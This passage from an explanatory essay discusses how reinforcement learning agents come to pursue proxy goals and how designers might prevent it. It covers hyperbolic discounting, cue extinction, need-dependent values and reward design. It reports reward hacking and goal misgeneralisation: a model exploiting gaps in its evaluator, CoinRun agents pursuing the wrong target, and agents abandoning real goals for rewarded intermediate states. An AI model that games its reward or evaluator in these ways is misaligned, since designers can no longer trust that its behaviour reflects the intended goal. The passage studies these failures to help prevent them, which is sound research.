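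Ainslie (2024), in *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*, replies that this doesn't separate addiction from ordinary goals, since the same reward process produces both. Evolution is too slow to set goals within a lifetime. Birth control makes many people better off and leaves them with fewer children, but we don't usually call it a failure. He suggests calling a proxy a hijacker only if the preference for it is temporary.

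One cause of temporary preferences is that people discount the future along a hyperbolic curve. A common version gives a reward of size $A$ after a delay $D$ the value

$$V = \frac{A}{1 + kD}$$

Let $k$ be 1 per day. A reward of 50 in ten days is worth 4.5 now, and a reward of 100 in fifteen days is worth 6.3, so a person prefers the larger reward. Ten days later, the smaller reward is available immediately and is worth 50, while the larger is worth 16.7. The person now takes the smaller reward and may regret it later.

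Ainslie's distinction could help a designer test an agent. If the robot plans to charge when the switch is far away, and chooses the dock light only when the switch is within reach, the light is a temptation and not a stable goal. But a stable preference may be what the designer fears. A robot that always wanted the light most would not count as hijacked in Ainslie's sense, though it would still have the wrong goal by its designer's standard.

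He also suggests that when people can't observe a goal directly, they adopt a proxy that is easy to recognise and stands out from its rivals, perhaps because it makes a good story or has the support of an authority. The proxy can then become a goal even if it predicts no outside reward. This resembles the role of salience in Brown and Young's mazes, but without a way to measure how much a proxy stands out, it is easier to explain why one became a goal than to predict which one will.

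### Breaking the link between cue and reward

A designer who suspects that a cue will become a proxy can vary it during training, and the experiments with coins and cheese support this. But the effect depends on how the designer makes the cue less reliable. Suppose the robot gets a charge half the times the light comes on, and never without the light. The Rescorla-Wagner rule gives the light a value of 0.5. If a charge is just as likely when the light stays off, the robot learns to predict a charge from the surroundings alone, and the light's value falls to zero.

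Brown and Jenkins's pigeons fit the second case, since they did not reliably peck a light that came on at times unrelated to the grain. Placing the coin at random also breaks the link in both directions, because the agent sometimes finds a coin away from the end and sometimes reaches the end without finding one. Just leaving out some of the rewards could backfire, as it does in animals that pursue a cue more vigorously when the reward is uncertain.

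The designer also has to think of the right cue and start early, because values from an early stage of training can persist. Letting the agent keep learning after training requires less of the designer. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent that kept learning on levels with the coin in a different place came to pursue the coin, although it received no reward information on those levels.

### Tying value to specific needs

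A designer could also make a cue's value depend on the current need, as in the *Rubicon* model, so that the dock light loses its value when the battery is full. The salt experiment suggests that brains can do something like this, and the Crafter agent learned to value water according to need without any special mechanism.

This protects against a proxy only when the need can be satisfied. A company's AGI with a drive to increase its bank balance might never have enough, so anything that predicted money would always attract it. The safeguard may also fail for steps far from the reward. Balleine's rats still pressed a lever for food when they were full, and an agent with long plans would have many such steps. Even where the safeguard works, it makes the light most attractive when the battery is nearly empty, which is when playing with the light would do the most harm.

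### Extinguishing the cue in several places

If the robot has already learned to value the light, the designer could repeatedly show it the light without giving it a charge. The effect of this training, called extinction, often doesn't carry over to new places, so it would make sense to train the robot in many different places. Even that may not be enough if the 2020 version of PVLV is right, because it ties extinction to each particular context. In that model, a robot that had learned in ten rooms that the light was useless would still value it in an eleventh. A real brain probably generalises between similar rooms, so training in ten might work for an ordinary eleventh room but not for a ship.

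Any second-order cue that gained its value from the light may also need to be extinguished separately. Good behaviour at the end of the process might be misleading. When Beigi and colleagues added a correct reward that suppressed open cheating, the model could still find where the evaluator's judgement differed from the correct answer. Longer training also fits the agent's desires to any mistakes in its reward function.

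### Designing the reward function

Byrnes urges researchers to give much more attention to the reward function. He points out that reinforcement learning textbooks contain a few paragraphs on what to reward and hundreds of pages on how to maximise the reward. The choice of reward matters a great deal, because an algorithm that learns to win board games would become very good at losing them if we reversed the rewards for winning and losing.

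The Crafter agent gained or lost 0.1 in reward for each change in health, but walking into lava ended the game without a penalty. The agent died this way in 69% of games, nearly always when it was short of food, water or energy. In that state, it was likely to lose health soon and could at best regain it later, when rewards counted for less. Naderi and colleagues added a penalty of 2 for dying. The agent stopped walking into lava and became much better at the two hardest tasks, eating a ripe plant and collecting a diamond. The researchers could make this correction because they had seen the agent fail thousands of times without causing harm.

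Rewarding instrumental goals can turn them into proxy goals. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a slight reward for an instrumental goal can lead an agent to abandon the real one. For example, suppose an agent earns 100 points each time it reaches the final goal, then needs 1,000 steps to reach it again. It earns about 0.1 points per step. If the designer also gives it 0.2 points for every step it spends at a halfway point, it earns twice as much by staying there forever.

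Byrnes thinks research on how the brain's innate drives produce compassion could suggest better reward functions, but he doesn't claim to have one that would make an AGI safe. Even the right reward function would leave part of the problem unsolved. The CoinRun agent earned points only for reaching the coin, which was what its designers wanted, and it still learned to run to the end of the level.
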